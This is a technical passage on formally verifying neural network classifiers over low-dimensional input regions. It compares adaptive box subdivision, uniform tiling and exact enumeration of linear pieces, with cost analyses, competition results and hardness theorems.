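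The termination proof assigns each cell a limit on how many more times it can be cut, and each cut lowers that limit by at least one. The initial limit comes from the precision of computer arithmetic. The proof takes 2⁻¹⁴⁹ as the smallest distance between two different numbers the computer can represent, so a side of length 1 can be halved at most 149 times. With two inputs, this gives a maximum depth of 298.

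The proof holds even if every check returns "unknown", so it guarantees that the program stops but not that it reaches a verdict. The limit is far too high to matter in practice, since cutting every cell to depth 298 would produce more than 10⁸⁹ cells. Any real run that keeps producing cells that cross the decision boundary will run out of time first.

According to Davis and colleagues, the proof assumes that the programs VERAPAK calls to prove cells and find counterexamples are sound and return an answer in finite time. The model also assumes that a sorting function from an external library, which determines the order in which the program cuts the sides, works as specified. The model uses exact real numbers, whereas the Python program rounds.

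To check the Python code, Davis and colleagues ran each function on 100,000 generated inputs and found no violation of the proved properties. The tests use a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 to allow for rounding, so they could miss a very narrow gap between two cells. The proof covers the geometry of the method but not the code, so the evidence for the code is limited to these checks at individual points.

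### Mapping the labels in a region

The same loop can prove that a region has one stated class or, with no class stated in advance, map which cells have which label. Any undecided cell, however small, leaves a region label unproved. In a map, undecided cells are unavoidable along the boundaries, so the useful measure is how much of the region they cover.

MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh* is a worked example of mapping. It fixes three of the network's five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (15,000 feet), the aircraft's own speed (954.6 feet per second) and the other aircraft's speed (1,050 feet per second). The two free inputs, the other aircraft's direction and heading, each cover a full circle from −π to π.

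For each box, the program runs the network at the centre and then uses a range check to test whether that label holds throughout the box. If the check fails, the program cuts the box into smaller ones. It drops any box narrower than 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees). The program processed 45,565 boxes and proved a label for 99.0% of the area. The remaining 1.0% contains the decision boundaries.

Halving a full circle nine times gives a width of 0.0123 radians, and a tenth halving would go below the limit. Covering the area with boxes of that width would take 512 × 512, or 262,144 boxes, so the adaptive method processed about a sixth as many. The undecided area equals about 2,600 of these smallest boxes.

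The resulting map has a small enclosed area of "strong right" advice between areas of "weak right" and "clear of conflict". MathWorks warns that the network may not be trustworthy there. A point check could easily have missed this area, but the program could not have given a single label to any box that contained part of the area and part of its surroundings. Subdivision can miss such an area only if it lies entirely within the undecided boxes.

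MathWorks contrasts the adaptive method with a uniform tiling that left 82% of its boxes unproved. That tiling covered the network's whole input space, dividing each of the five inputs into eight parts to make 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. Most of the gap between 82% of boxes undecided and 1.0% of the area undecided could come from fixing three inputs and using much smaller boxes, so the gap doesn't measure how much adaptive cutting helps.

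MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* also gives results for a finer tiling, with twelve parts per input and 248,832 boxes. The program proved 88,334 of them and left 64.5% undecided. The undecided share fell by 17.5 percentage points, with over seven times as many boxes as before. Each box still spans 30 degrees in both angles and about 5,000 feet in distance, so many of them probably contain more than one label. Every proved box had the label "clear of conflict", so the program verified no region where the network advises a turn.

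Uniform tiling has the practical advantage that a program can check all its boxes in parallel, because they are known in advance. The adaptive method has to wait for one round of results before it can choose the next boxes.

PREMAP, which served as the exact comparison for RF-ProVe, is also a mapping method that searches for the inputs that give a desired output. It can keep part of a cell when the range check fails for the whole cell. The linear lower bound is positive on one side of a line or plane, so the desired output holds throughout that part of the cell. With several rival classes, PREMAP keeps the part where the bounds against all of them are positive.

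This can describe a slanted boundary much better than boxes can. If the margin on the unit square is x + y − 1, the linear bound is exact, and one check identifies the whole triangle where the label holds. Boxes would leave a staircase of undecided cells along the diagonal at any depth. For a curved boundary, PREMAP still has to subdivide, and its proved pieces cover a growing share of the wanted set but may never cover all of it. On the Dubinsrejoin task, it reached 79% coverage and left the remaining 21% unproved, but not refuted.

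### How these programs fare on networks with few inputs

Results from the 2026 verification competition suggest that programs can now settle most questions about regions with two free inputs. One benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, has 32 networks with two inputs and one output. For each network, a program must decide whether the output stays above or below a given number on a square of side 4. The largest network has 67 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that five programs solved all 32 problems, including 20 in which the claim was true and 12 in which it was false. In another benchmark with two free inputs, based on an object detector, four programs solved all 39 problems.

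One of the five perfect scores came from SobolBox, which searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if the values it finds do not violate it. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". All 20 such answers on the two-input networks were right, but on image-generating networks with five inputs, SobolBox received two penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

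The ACAS Xu benchmark gives some idea of how much cutting contributes. It has 186 problems, each with five inputs, and the claim to be proved is true in 139 of them. The table lists how many of those 139 each program proved within a time limit of about two minutes.

| Program | Type of bound | Cutting | Proved, of 139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | linear | none | 54 |
| Agate | intervals | inputs | 85 |
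| CORA | zonotopes | inputs and ReLUs | 137 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | inputs or ReLUs | 139 |
| α,β-CROWN | linear | inputs or ReLUs | 139 |

Splitting a ReLU means treating its on and off cases as separate problems. Ladner and colleagues do not record which kind of splitting the more flexible programs used on each benchmark, so those programs' scores cannot be credited to input splitting alone.

The results for SuperSimple and Agate are easier to interpret. SuperSimple computes linear bounds once on the whole region and stops if they fail to prove the claim. Agate uses interval arithmetic, the loosest of the methods, but repeatedly splits the input region, and it proved 31 more claims than SuperSimple. A bug in how Agate wrote its counterexamples reduced its overall competition score to zero but did not affect these proofs. Loose bounds with splitting therefore did better here than tighter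 bounds without it. On the two-input networks, however, Agate proved only 6 of the 20 true claims and CORA proved 19.

A problem with few inputs can still be hard if the region is large or the margin is small. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the networks have six inputs and only 275 parameters, and the task is to verify the stability of a flying robot's controller. Two programs proved all 68 true claims, but PyRAT proved none, despite its perfect scores on ACAS Xu and the two-input networks.

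## The cost of depth in one, two and three dimensions

The number of cells in a proof depends on how many inputs are free and on where the margin is too small for the range check. Around a single decision boundary, subdividing only the cells that fail takes far fewer checks than a uniform grid, but it saves no checks if the margin is too small throughout the region.

In the counts below, each cut halves every side of a cell, so it produces two cells when there is one free input, four when there are two and eight when there are three. With d free inputs, a program that halves one side at a time needs d successive cuts to reach cells of the same size.

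### One flat boundary

Halving every side k times gives 2^k cells along each side of the region, or 2^(kd) in all. Now suppose that the region is the unit interval, square or cube, that it contains one flat boundary at x₁ = 1/3, and that the range check settles every cell that the boundary does not cross. (The value 1/3 never falls on a cut.) At depth k the boundary crosses a single layer of 2^(k(d−1)) cells. Each cell fills 2^(−kd) of the region, so the undecided share is

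2^(k(d−1)) × 2^(−kd) = 2^(−k),

whatever the number of inputs. It drops below 1% at depth 7 and below 0.1% at depth 10.

The amount of work does depend on the number of inputs. The program checks the whole region once, then checks 2^d smaller cells for every cell that it cuts:

1 + 2^d × (1 + 2^(d−1) + 2^(2(d−1)) + … + 2^((k−1)(d−1))).

This equals 1 + 2k for one input, 4 × 2^k − 3 for two, and (8 × 4^k − 5)/3 for three.

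| Free inputs | Depth 7, adaptive | Depth 7, uniform grid | Depth 10, adaptive | Depth 10, uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 128 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 509 | 16,384 | 4,093 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 43,689 | 2,097,152 | 2,796,201 | 1,073,741,824 |

Reducing the undecided share from under 1% to under 0.1% takes six more checks with one free input and about 2.75 million more with three. Even so, the adaptive run at depth 10 in three dimensions needs 384 times fewer checks than the grid. Such reductions are why Sharp and Jacobson's program could build its tree around a solid shape in 0.61 seconds.

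These counts apply to a program that maps the labels in a region. A program that tests a region label would stop at its first counterexample, which must exist because the boundary crosses the region.

### The quadtree and octree theorems

Researchers in computer graphics worked out these growth rates decades ago. A quadtree stores a picture by cutting it into four squares and cutting each square again until every piece has a single colour. An octree does the same for a solid object, with eight cubes per cut. In *Linear Transformation of Pictures Represented by Quad Trees*, Hunter and Steiglitz (1979) restate their theorem that a program can build a polygon's quadtree in time of order v + p + q, where v is the number of corners, p the perimeter in pixel widths and q the depth.

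Hunter also bounded the size of the tree. Samet (1984) explains in *The Quadtree and Related Hierarchical Data Structures* that the number of cells is at most of order p + q, and that some polygons reach that order. The perimeter term, p, matches the two-input formula, where the boundary is 2^k pixels long and the program checks about four cells per pixel. The depth term, q, matters for very small polygons. A polygon that fits inside a single pixel has almost no perimeter, but the program still has to subdivide down to that pixel. With one free input the boundary is a point, so the program checks only the cells on this descent.

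*The Octree Encoding Method for Efficient Solid Modeling* (Meagher, 1982) shows that the number of cells needed for a solid is on the order of its surface area divided by the square of the smallest cell's side. Halving that side therefore multiplies the count by about four, not eight. The same principle holds in higher dimensions, and Samet (1988) calls quadtrees "somewhat like dimension-reducing devices" in *An Overview of Quadtrees, Octrees, and Related Hierarchical Data Structures*. For boxes, *Analysis of the n-Dimensional Quadtree Decomposition for Arbitrary Hyperrectangles* (Faloutsos, Jagadish and Manolopoulos, 1997) gives an exact formula for the average number of cells. The formula agrees with earlier findings that the count depends on the box's surface, not its volume.

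The theorem has exceptions, which Samet's 1988 survey calls "pathological cases". At a given depth, the worst picture is a checkerboard, because every cell has to be cut down to single pixels. The tent network's labels form a one-dimensional checkerboard. With 20 tents, each of the 1,048,576 cells at depth 20 contains a label change, so no range check can succeed up to that depth. A program would process 2,097,151 cells to reach that depth, compared with 41 for a single boundary.

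When a classifier's boundary falls on a cut, range checks leave the cells on both sides undecided at every depth, because the margin is zero on the boundary. Moving the boundary in the example from 1/3 to 1/2 would therefore double the number of undecided cells. Pictures do not have this problem, because every pixel has a definite colour, and a quadtree can represent a square exactly if the square's edges fall on the cuts.

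### Slanted, curved and repeated boundaries

With two free inputs, we can count the cells on any smooth boundary by following it across the grid. It enters a new cell each time it crosses a grid line. If it travels a total distance H horizontally and V vertically, counting movement in both directions, it crosses about

2^k × (H + V)

cells at depth k. The flat boundary in the example has H = 0 and V = 1. A slanted line that runs from near one corner of the square to near the opposite corner has H and V both close to 1, so it crosses about twice as many cells. A circle of diameter D travels 2D in each direction, which gives 4D × 2^k cells. For the disc of radius 0.2 that the five point checks missed, this is 1.6 times as many as for the flat boundary.

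With three free inputs, the areas of the surface's shadows on the three coordinate planes replace H and V. Where two sheets of the surface cast the same shadow, as on a sphere, that area counts twice. A plane through the centre of the unit cube, tilted equally towards all three axes, has three shadows of area 0.75, so it crosses about 2.25 × 4^k cells. Once the cells are small enough, curvature has no separate effect, and a wavy boundary crosses more cells only because its shadows have a larger total area.

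The work for separate boundaries adds up. Ten parallel lines leave ten times as many undecided cells as one if the cells are narrower than the gaps between the lines. The program can't prove anything about wider cells and has to cut them all. Hunter and Steiglitz's theorem for rotating or stretching a picture has the same form, with work that includes the total perimeter of all the regions and one depth term per region.

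MathWorks' collision-avoidance map has 45,565 boxes, about 22 times the 2,045 that the formula gives for one flat boundary at the same depth of nine halvings. The map has several boundaries, some of them curved, and its range checks are not exact, so the factor of 22 can't be attributed to any one of these causes.

### How looseness widens the undecided band

So far we have assumed that the range check fails only on cells that the boundary crosses. A real check also fails on nearby cells where the margin is positive but smaller than the looseness. Suppose the margin at each point equals its distance from the boundary, and the looseness equals the cell's width w. A cell whose nearest edge is a distance a from the boundary then gets the lower bound a − w, so it passes only if its distance from the boundary is greater than its width.

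For the boundary at 1/3, this adds one undecided layer on each side of the layer the boundary crosses. The undecided share becomes 3 × 2^(−k), so getting it below 1% takes depth 9 instead of 7.

| Free inputs | Exact check, depth 7 | Looseness equal to width, depth 9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 49 | about 3 times |
| 2 | 509 | 6,117 | 12 times |
| 3 | 43,689 | 2,097,097 | 48 times |

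The wider band accounts for a factor of 3 in every row. The two extra levels of cutting contribute the rest, a factor of 4 with two inputs and 16 with three. The benefit of a tighter range check therefore grows quickly with the number of free inputs, which helps justify its extra computation per cell.

More generally, if the looseness is ρ times the change in margin across one cell, the undecided band is about 2ρ + 1 cells thick. When looseness is proportional to cell width, ρ is constant, so the band stays the same number of cells thick as the cells shrink. When looseness falls with the square of the width, as it can for smooth functions, ρ shrinks with the cells and the band's thickness approaches one cell.

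### A true label with a thin margin

A region label can be true and still cost as much to prove as a uniform grid. Let s be the average of the free inputs, each between 0 and 1, and take the margin

g = ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s + 0.99).

Both ReLUs are always on, so the margin is 0.01 everywhere and the region contains no boundary. On a cell of side w, interval arithmetic gives the bound 0.01 − w. Cells of side 1/64 fail and cells of side 1/128 pass, so the program must cut the entire region to depth 7. That takes 128 cells with one free input, 16,384 with two and 2,097,152 with three.

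An adaptive program does slightly worse than the grid because it first tries and fails to verify all the larger cells. In total it checks 255 cells in one dimension, 21,845 in two and 2,396,745 in three. Someone who knew in advance that depth 7 was sufficient could skip the larger cells, but usually nobody knows this.

The cost falls sharply if the margin is thin only in part of the region. The next table keeps the looseness equal to the cell width and the smallest margin at 0.01. In the first two rows, the margin rises by 1 for each unit of distance from the place where it is smallest. (In the first row, the distance is the largest difference in any one input.)

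| Where the margin is 0.01 | 1 free input | 2 free inputs | 3 free inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one point, 1/3 along every side | 35 | 181 | 1,001 |
| Wherever x₁ = 1/3 | 35 | 1,253 | 98,249 |
| Everywhere | 255 | 21,845 | 2,396,745 |

All nine runs end with a proof at depth 7. With three free inputs, the hardest run takes about 2,400 times as many checks as the easiest, although both have the same smallest margin. The smallest margin and the final depth are therefore not enough to predict the number of checks, which also depends on whether the margin is thin at a point, along a surface or throughout the region.

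If the looseness is C times the cell width and the margin is m everywhere, each side needs slightly more than C/m cells, or about (C/m)^d in total. Reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.001 in the example raises the required depth to 10, and the proof with three free inputs then needs over a billion cells. A check with looseness w² instead of w would prove the original example at depth 4, with 16, 256 or 4,096 cells for one, two or three free inputs. Affine arithmetic would prove it with a single check, as it did in the earlier example with a constant margin of 0.5. The original proof needs millions of cells in three dimensions because the network's margin is thin and the check is loose.

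Visiting the cells in a better order does not help here. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, judging by their depth and how far the bound falls below zero. It was up to 80 times as fast as existing programs on small colour photographs, and the gains were greatest where the claim was false. If there is no counterexample, the program still has to prove every subproblem. Its subproblems fix whether particular ReLUs are on or off, but the same reasoning applies to cells of the input region.

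The growth in the number of undecided cells from one depth to the next indicates whether a program's difficulty is confined to a boundary or is everywhere. With two free inputs, the number doubles at each level in the first case and quadruples in the second. The number of patches on Swaminathan and Akgün's image surfaces grew by a factor of about 3.3 per halving, which is closer to quadrupling.

### Measured costs for changes to an image

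Changing the brightness of a photograph moves it along a line through the input space, however many pixels it has. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) measured how much computation it takes to prove that a classifier's label survives such changes. They varied brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness alone, or brightness and contrast together. An extra layer in front of the network computes the altered image, so that the bounds reflect how the pixels vary together. GPUPoly performs the range check using linear bounds.

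They compared three ways of choosing the cells. The first halves any cell that fails. The second uses a uniform grid whose cell size they estimated beforehand in a separate search. The third, their own program VeeP, predicts how large the next cell can be. Each region extended to the smallest change for which a grid search had found a counterexample, so the methods had to prove the label almost up to a decision boundary. The table gives the share of this distance that each method proved and the average time over 50 images.

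| Classifier | Changes | Halving | Uniform grid | VeeP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, digits | brightness | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min | 100%, 0.5 min |
| Convolutional, digits | brightness and contrast | 98%, 35 min | 81%, 77 min | 99%, 26 min |
| Fully connected, digits | brightness | 100%, 12 min | 100%, 13 min | 100%, 1.9 min |
| Fully connected, digits | brightness and contrast | 59%, 86 min | 62%, 82 min | 94%, 55 min |
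| Small ResNet, photographs | brightness | 100%, 32 min | 89%, 61 min | 100%, 7.9 min |
| Small ResNet, photographs | brightness and contrast | 49%, 145 min | 30%, 164 min | 96%, 73 min |

The time limit was 90 minutes on one graphics processor, except in the last row, where it was three hours on eight.

Every method took much longer with a second free input. On the convolutional network, halving took about 30 times as long with two free inputs as with one. On the other two networks, halving had verified only about half of the distance when time ran out. These times don't translate directly into cell counts, because some checks take longer than others and the time limit cut some runs short.

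Adaptive cutting also saved much less than the flat-boundary count suggests. For one flat boundary and one free input, halving to depth 7 ideally needs 15 cells and the uniform grid needs 128, a ratio of more than 8. In a separate experiment with one change and no time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as the grid, so halving was only about 2.3 times as fast as the grid.

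Part of the explanation is that large cells take a long time to check. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that, on large networks, the time for one check rises roughly exponentially with the width of the cell, because the range check does more work to refine its bounds. The few failed checks near the top of the tree are therefore slow, which may be why the grid sometimes did better than halving. For changes in lightness on a small AlexNet, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, the grid proved 52% of the distance within the limit and halving proved only 17%.

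The other part is how the bound changes with width. They found that an exponential curve fits it well, which we can write as

bound ≈ m − c(e^(γw) − 1),

where m is the margin at the start of the cell, w is its width, and c and γ are positive constants fitted to earlier checks. For small w this is close to m − cγw, the kind of straight-line fall that the earlier examples assumed. For larger w it drops much faster, because more ReLUs might switch within the cell. In a small network that they work through by hand, the bound stays at 2.8 while no ReLU can switch. It falls by 1 per unit of width once one ReLU can switch, and by 2.2 per unit once a second can.

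Solving for the width at which the bound reaches zero gives

w = ln(1 + m/c)/γ.

Doubling the margin adds at most ln(2)/γ to this width, whereas it would double the width if the margin fell in a straight line. If c and γ change little along the path, places with quite different margins need cells of similar size, so a uniform grid is less wasteful than the ideal counts imply.

VeeP uses this curve to choose the width of each cell. It runs the classifier at the start of the unproved part to find m, fits the curve to its most recent checks, and picks the width that should prove the most distance per second while keeping the bound positive. If the check fails, it tries a narrower cell. A wrong prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the range check still has to succeed. If a cell of width 0.00001 fails, VeeP treats the cell as containing a counterexample and stops, although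 the failed check only leaves the cell undecided.

VeeP took about 1.2 times as long as a hypothetical program that always used the best next cell width. Choosing better widths could therefore save little more time on these problems, and any large speedup would have to come from a better range check.

### Cells that keep a piece of the boundary

Boxes with a single label leave a staircase of undecided cells along a slanted boundary. For maps made of straight segments, *Digitizing the Plane with Cells of Nonuniform Size* (Samet, Shaffer and Webber, 1987) analyses a rule that stops subdividing much earlier. The program stops dividing a cell when it contains only part of one segment, or only one corner point and the segments that meet there, and stores those segments with the cell.

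Subdivision under this rule always stops at a finite depth. If the corner points lie on a 2^b by 2^b grid, the depth is at most about 4b. A road map with 764 segments on a 512 by 512 grid needed 2,701 cells and a depth of 12, well below the worst-case limit of 38.

With two free inputs, the decision boundary of a ReLU network usually consists of straight segments too, because the network computes a single affine function on each linear piece. A program that has identified the linear piece it is working on can calculate exactly where the margin reaches zero there, so it doesn't need to keep subdividing around the boundary.

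## Exact checking by the network's linear pieces

Boxes leave cells undecided along a decision boundary because the program cuts at fixed positions, regardless of the network. A ReLU network changes its slope only where the input of some ReLU crosses zero. If the program cuts the region there instead, the network is linear on each piece, and the program can check the label on each piece exactly.

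Exact checking only has to test the corners of each linear piece. On one piece, the stated class's lead over each rival is affine, and an affine function on a bounded piece with flat sides is lowest at a corner. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so it is also lowest at a corner. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes verification with linear pieces as checking these corners. Agreement at these few points therefore proves the label for the whole piece, because the weights determine how the margin behaves between them.

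### A network with three ReLUs

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs in its first layer and one in its second:

p = ReLU(10x − 2), q = ReLU(10x − 3), r = ReLU(p − 2q − 0.5).

Class 1 always scores 0.4 and class 2 scores r, so the margin of class 1 is 0.4 − r. Bisecting the interval to depth 5 and checking the ends of all 32 cells returns class 1 at every endpoint.

An exact check starts with the first layer, whose two ReLUs have zero input at x = 0.2 and x = 0.3. These points divide the input interval into three pieces. The third ReLU's input is affine on each piece, so its values at the two ends show whether it crosses zero. If those values are a at the left end and b at the right, with opposite signs, the crossing is a fraction a/(a − b) of the way from left to right.

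Between 0.2 and 0.3 it rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so it crosses zero halfway, at 0.25. Between 0.3 and 1 it falls from 0.5 to −6.5, so it crosses zero one fourteenth of the way along, at 0.35. Adding cuts at these two points completes the list.

| Piece | Margin | At left end | At right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 2.9 − 10x | 0.4 | −0.1 |
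| 0.3 to 0.35 | 10x − 3.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The input 0.3 is a counterexample. The two sloping formulas equal zero at 0.29 and 0.31, so the decision boundary lies at exactly those points. If the score of class 1 were 0.6 instead, the lowest margin at the ends of the pieces would be 0.1, and checking these six points would prove the region label.

### Lines through image classifiers

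ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur used to find the hidden band of "strong left" advice, does the same along a line through an input space of any dimension. It works through the network layer by layer and cuts each piece of the line wherever a ReLU in the next layer switches on or off. For max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in a small window, it cuts wherever a different value becomes the largest.

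Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the calculation on three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The line from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 or 14,100 linear pieces, depending on the classifier. The calculation often took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took more than an hour, mostly because of very large max-pooling layers, and storing the intermediate values often required hundreds of gigabytes.

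These counts are far below the theoretical maximum. A layer of n ReLUs can cut each existing piece of a line into at most n + 1 pieces, so the total is at most the product of (n + 1) over all the layers. For five layers of 32 ReLUs, this bound is 33⁵, or about 39 million. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses the bound to judge how many of the possible pieces a network has. Hanin and Rolnick found that the count stays close to the number of neurons, which would suggest a few hundred pieces for a network with five layers of 32 ReLUs.

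The number of pieces also depends on how the network was trained. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests, networks trained against adversarial inputs had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so checking them exactly takes less computation.

### Planes and solids

Lines across a two-dimensional region leave gaps, so proving a label for the whole region requires two-dimensional pieces. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) extends the exact method to flat two-dimensional regions. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) present a tool based on the same idea and use it to draw decision boundaries and patch networks.

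Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute the pieces on a flat polygon as follows.

1. Draw the line on which each ReLU in the first layer switches.
2. Find every point where these lines cross each other or the edge of the polygon, and join neighbouring points on each line.
3. Trace the closed loops in the resulting network of edges. Each loop encloses one piece.
4. On each piece, work out where the ReLUs of the next layer switch, which is again along straight lines, and repeat.

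Finally, the program finds the decision boundary in each piece by drawing the line where the top two scores are equal. A ReLU in a later layer can switch along a line that bends from one piece to the next, so the program has to treat each piece separately.

n straight lines divide a region with two free inputs into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, or 500,501 for 1,000 lines. SplineCam found 132,000 pieces in 134 seconds, nearly 1,000 per second, on an untrained network with one layer of 1,000 ReLUs and 8 million parameters. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces, about 2.4 per second, on VGG16, a deep image classifier with 138 million parameters.

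Some of this work is redundant. Neighbouring pieces share edges, so a program that handles each piece separately calculates the same new corner twice with two free inputs and four times with three. The method in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) avoids this by storing only corners and edges. For each ReLU in turn, the program runs the network at all the corners and finds the edges where the ReLU's input has opposite signs at the two ends. It cuts each of these edges where that input is zero, then joins the new corners that lie on the same face.

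Berzins tested the method on networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and between one and ten inputs. It handled millions of corners and edges in seconds on one consumer graphics card, and was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam with two inputs. It was impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. More recently, *Hyperlyve* (2026) enumerated pieces in parallel to prove stability exactly.

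If only the decision boundary matters, the program can discard most edges early. It drops an edge when each later neuron has the same sign at both ends, because none of them can then switch sign along the edge. For a network representing a rabbit's outline in two dimensions, this cut the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228.

### Settling the cells on a boundary

Exact cutting can finish the cells that box subdivision leaves undecided. In a small cell, most ReLUs stay on or stay off, and a range check identifies many of these, so the program has few switching lines to draw. Each resulting piece either has one label or contains a straight section of the boundary whose position the program can calculate. On the collision-avoidance map with 1.0% of its area undecided, this would leave only the boundary lines undecided, and they have no area.

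Exact checking also settles claims where the output can equal the bound, such as the claim that the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1. After the program cuts the input square along its diagonal, the outputs at the corners of the two triangles are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which proves the claim.

The surfaces stretched between four images need an extra step because the product uv in their blending formula makes even first-layer ReLUs switch along curves. Replacing each patch with two flat triangles that share its corners would make the cuts straight, but it would test a slightly different surface. Of the six ImageNet classifiers in that experiment, only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are built from ReLUs. The other four use smooth functions, so they have no linear pieces to list.

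Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) point out in *DISCO Verification* that the pieces depend only on the network and the region, so a program can find them once and then check any number of properties on them. Box subdivision usually has to start again for each new property, because the cells it needs depend on the margin.

### How the number of pieces grows

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse the cost for any number of inputs and layers. They count the output layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers of ReLUs. With d inputs, n flat cuts produce at most on the order of n^d pieces, and each hidden layer can cut every existing piece that many times. The total is therefore on the order of

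n^((ℓ−1)d).

For each piece, the program solves linear programs (optimisation problems that computers solve quickly) to confirm that the piece exists and to find the lowest margin on it. The next table gives the value of this expression for hidden layers of 100 ReLUs.

| Hidden layers | 1 free input | 2 free inputs | 3 free inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 million | 10¹² |
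| 3 | 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |

For a fixed number of layers and inputs, the computation required for exact checking is polynomial in the network's width, but the exponent can be high. With three hidden layers and three inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound on computation by 2⁹, or 512.

Real networks usually have far fewer pieces. For networks with random or trained weights, Berzins uses an estimate that grows no faster than N^d/d!, where N is the total number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. For comparison with the bottom row of the table, this formula gives 300, 45,000 and 4.5 million pieces for 300 neurons with one, two and three inputs.

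### Why no method can do much better in general

Froese and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, listing the pieces is essentially the best possible approach for the hardest networks. The hypothesis is a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. An example of a condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The conjecture is that for any method, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n, so a method could take 2^(n/10) steps but not 2^√n.

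Froese and colleagues connect such puzzles to networks through a related problem, which is to pick one person from each of k teams so that everyone picked knows everyone else. They give each person a number and build a network with one hidden layer and one input per team. The output gains up to one point for each input that matches the number of someone on its team, and up to one point for each pair of inputs that matches two people who know each other. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum, which lets a few ReLUs recognise a pair from the sum of two inputs. The output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 only if a suitable group exists. Otherwise, its maximum is at least one point lower.

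A fast method for checking the network would therefore solve the team problem so fast that the hypothesis would be false. So if the hypothesis is true, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Froese and colleagues also rule out a method whose exponent grows only with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product.

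Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking a network with one hidden layer and many inputs remains hard even when the inputs are restricted to a small region, as long as the region contains a ball of inputs.

The qualifier "essentially" is needed because Froese and colleagues leave open whether a faster method could multiply the exponent by a constant below 1. Halving the exponent would reduce the million steps for one hidden layer and three inputs to a thousand. The results also describe how the number of steps grows, so they don't set a minimum for a particular case such as three inputs and two hidden layers.

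### One input and many layers

Even with one free input, the problem is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. Specifically, it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes the output positive in a ReLU network with one input and one output. If the output is a rival class's score minus the stated class's score, this is the same as deciding whether a counterexample exists, apart from ties.

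The proof encodes many choices in one number, just as the digits of 472 encode three choices from ten options each. Froese and colleagues build a network whose first k hidden layers extract the k digits of its input one at a time, using staircase functions made from ReLUs. Each digit selects a variable of a logical formula to set to true, and a few further layers check whether the formula holds. The output is positive for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied by setting k variables to true and the rest to false. A single input can therefore encode as many choices as k separate inputs, if the network has enough layers to extract them.

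In the tent network, k tents produce 2^k linear pieces, so 20 tents produce 1,048,576. Suppose we raise the fixed score of "low" from 1/2 to 1.1. The tents never exceed 1, so the label is now "low" everywhere, with a margin of at least 0.1. But a program that proves this by listing the pieces still has to check all 1,048,577 endpoints.

A linear range check can prove the same label without any cutting. If z is the output of the second-to-last tent, which lies between 0 and 1, the margin is 1.1 − 2z + 4 ReLU(z − 1/2). The line (z − 1/2)/2 lies below this last ReLU, and substituting it gives

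1.1 − 2z + 2z − 1 = 0.1.

The same kind of bound shows that every earlier tent's output stays between 0 and 1, so the work grows only linearly with the number of tents. The label may therefore still be easy to prove even when the network has so many pieces that listing them would take a long time. NP-hardness means only that no method can be fast on every deep network, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution.

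It makes sense to try a range check first and list pieces only in the cells where it fails. With one to three free inputs and a few layers, the list is often short enough to finish. For deep networks, having few inputs helps only if the network also has few pieces in the region.

### Exact Lipschitz constants are as hard to find

Proving a cell's label from its centre requires an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. The smallest such bound is the Lipschitz constant, which for a ReLU network is the steepest slope on any linear piece. In the example with three ReLUs, the slopes are 0, −10 and 10, so the constant is 10. A program can find the constant by listing all the pieces, but it can then check the margin directly and no longer needs the constant.

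Froese and colleagues show that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, when the number of inputs is unlimited. With one input and unlimited layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor.

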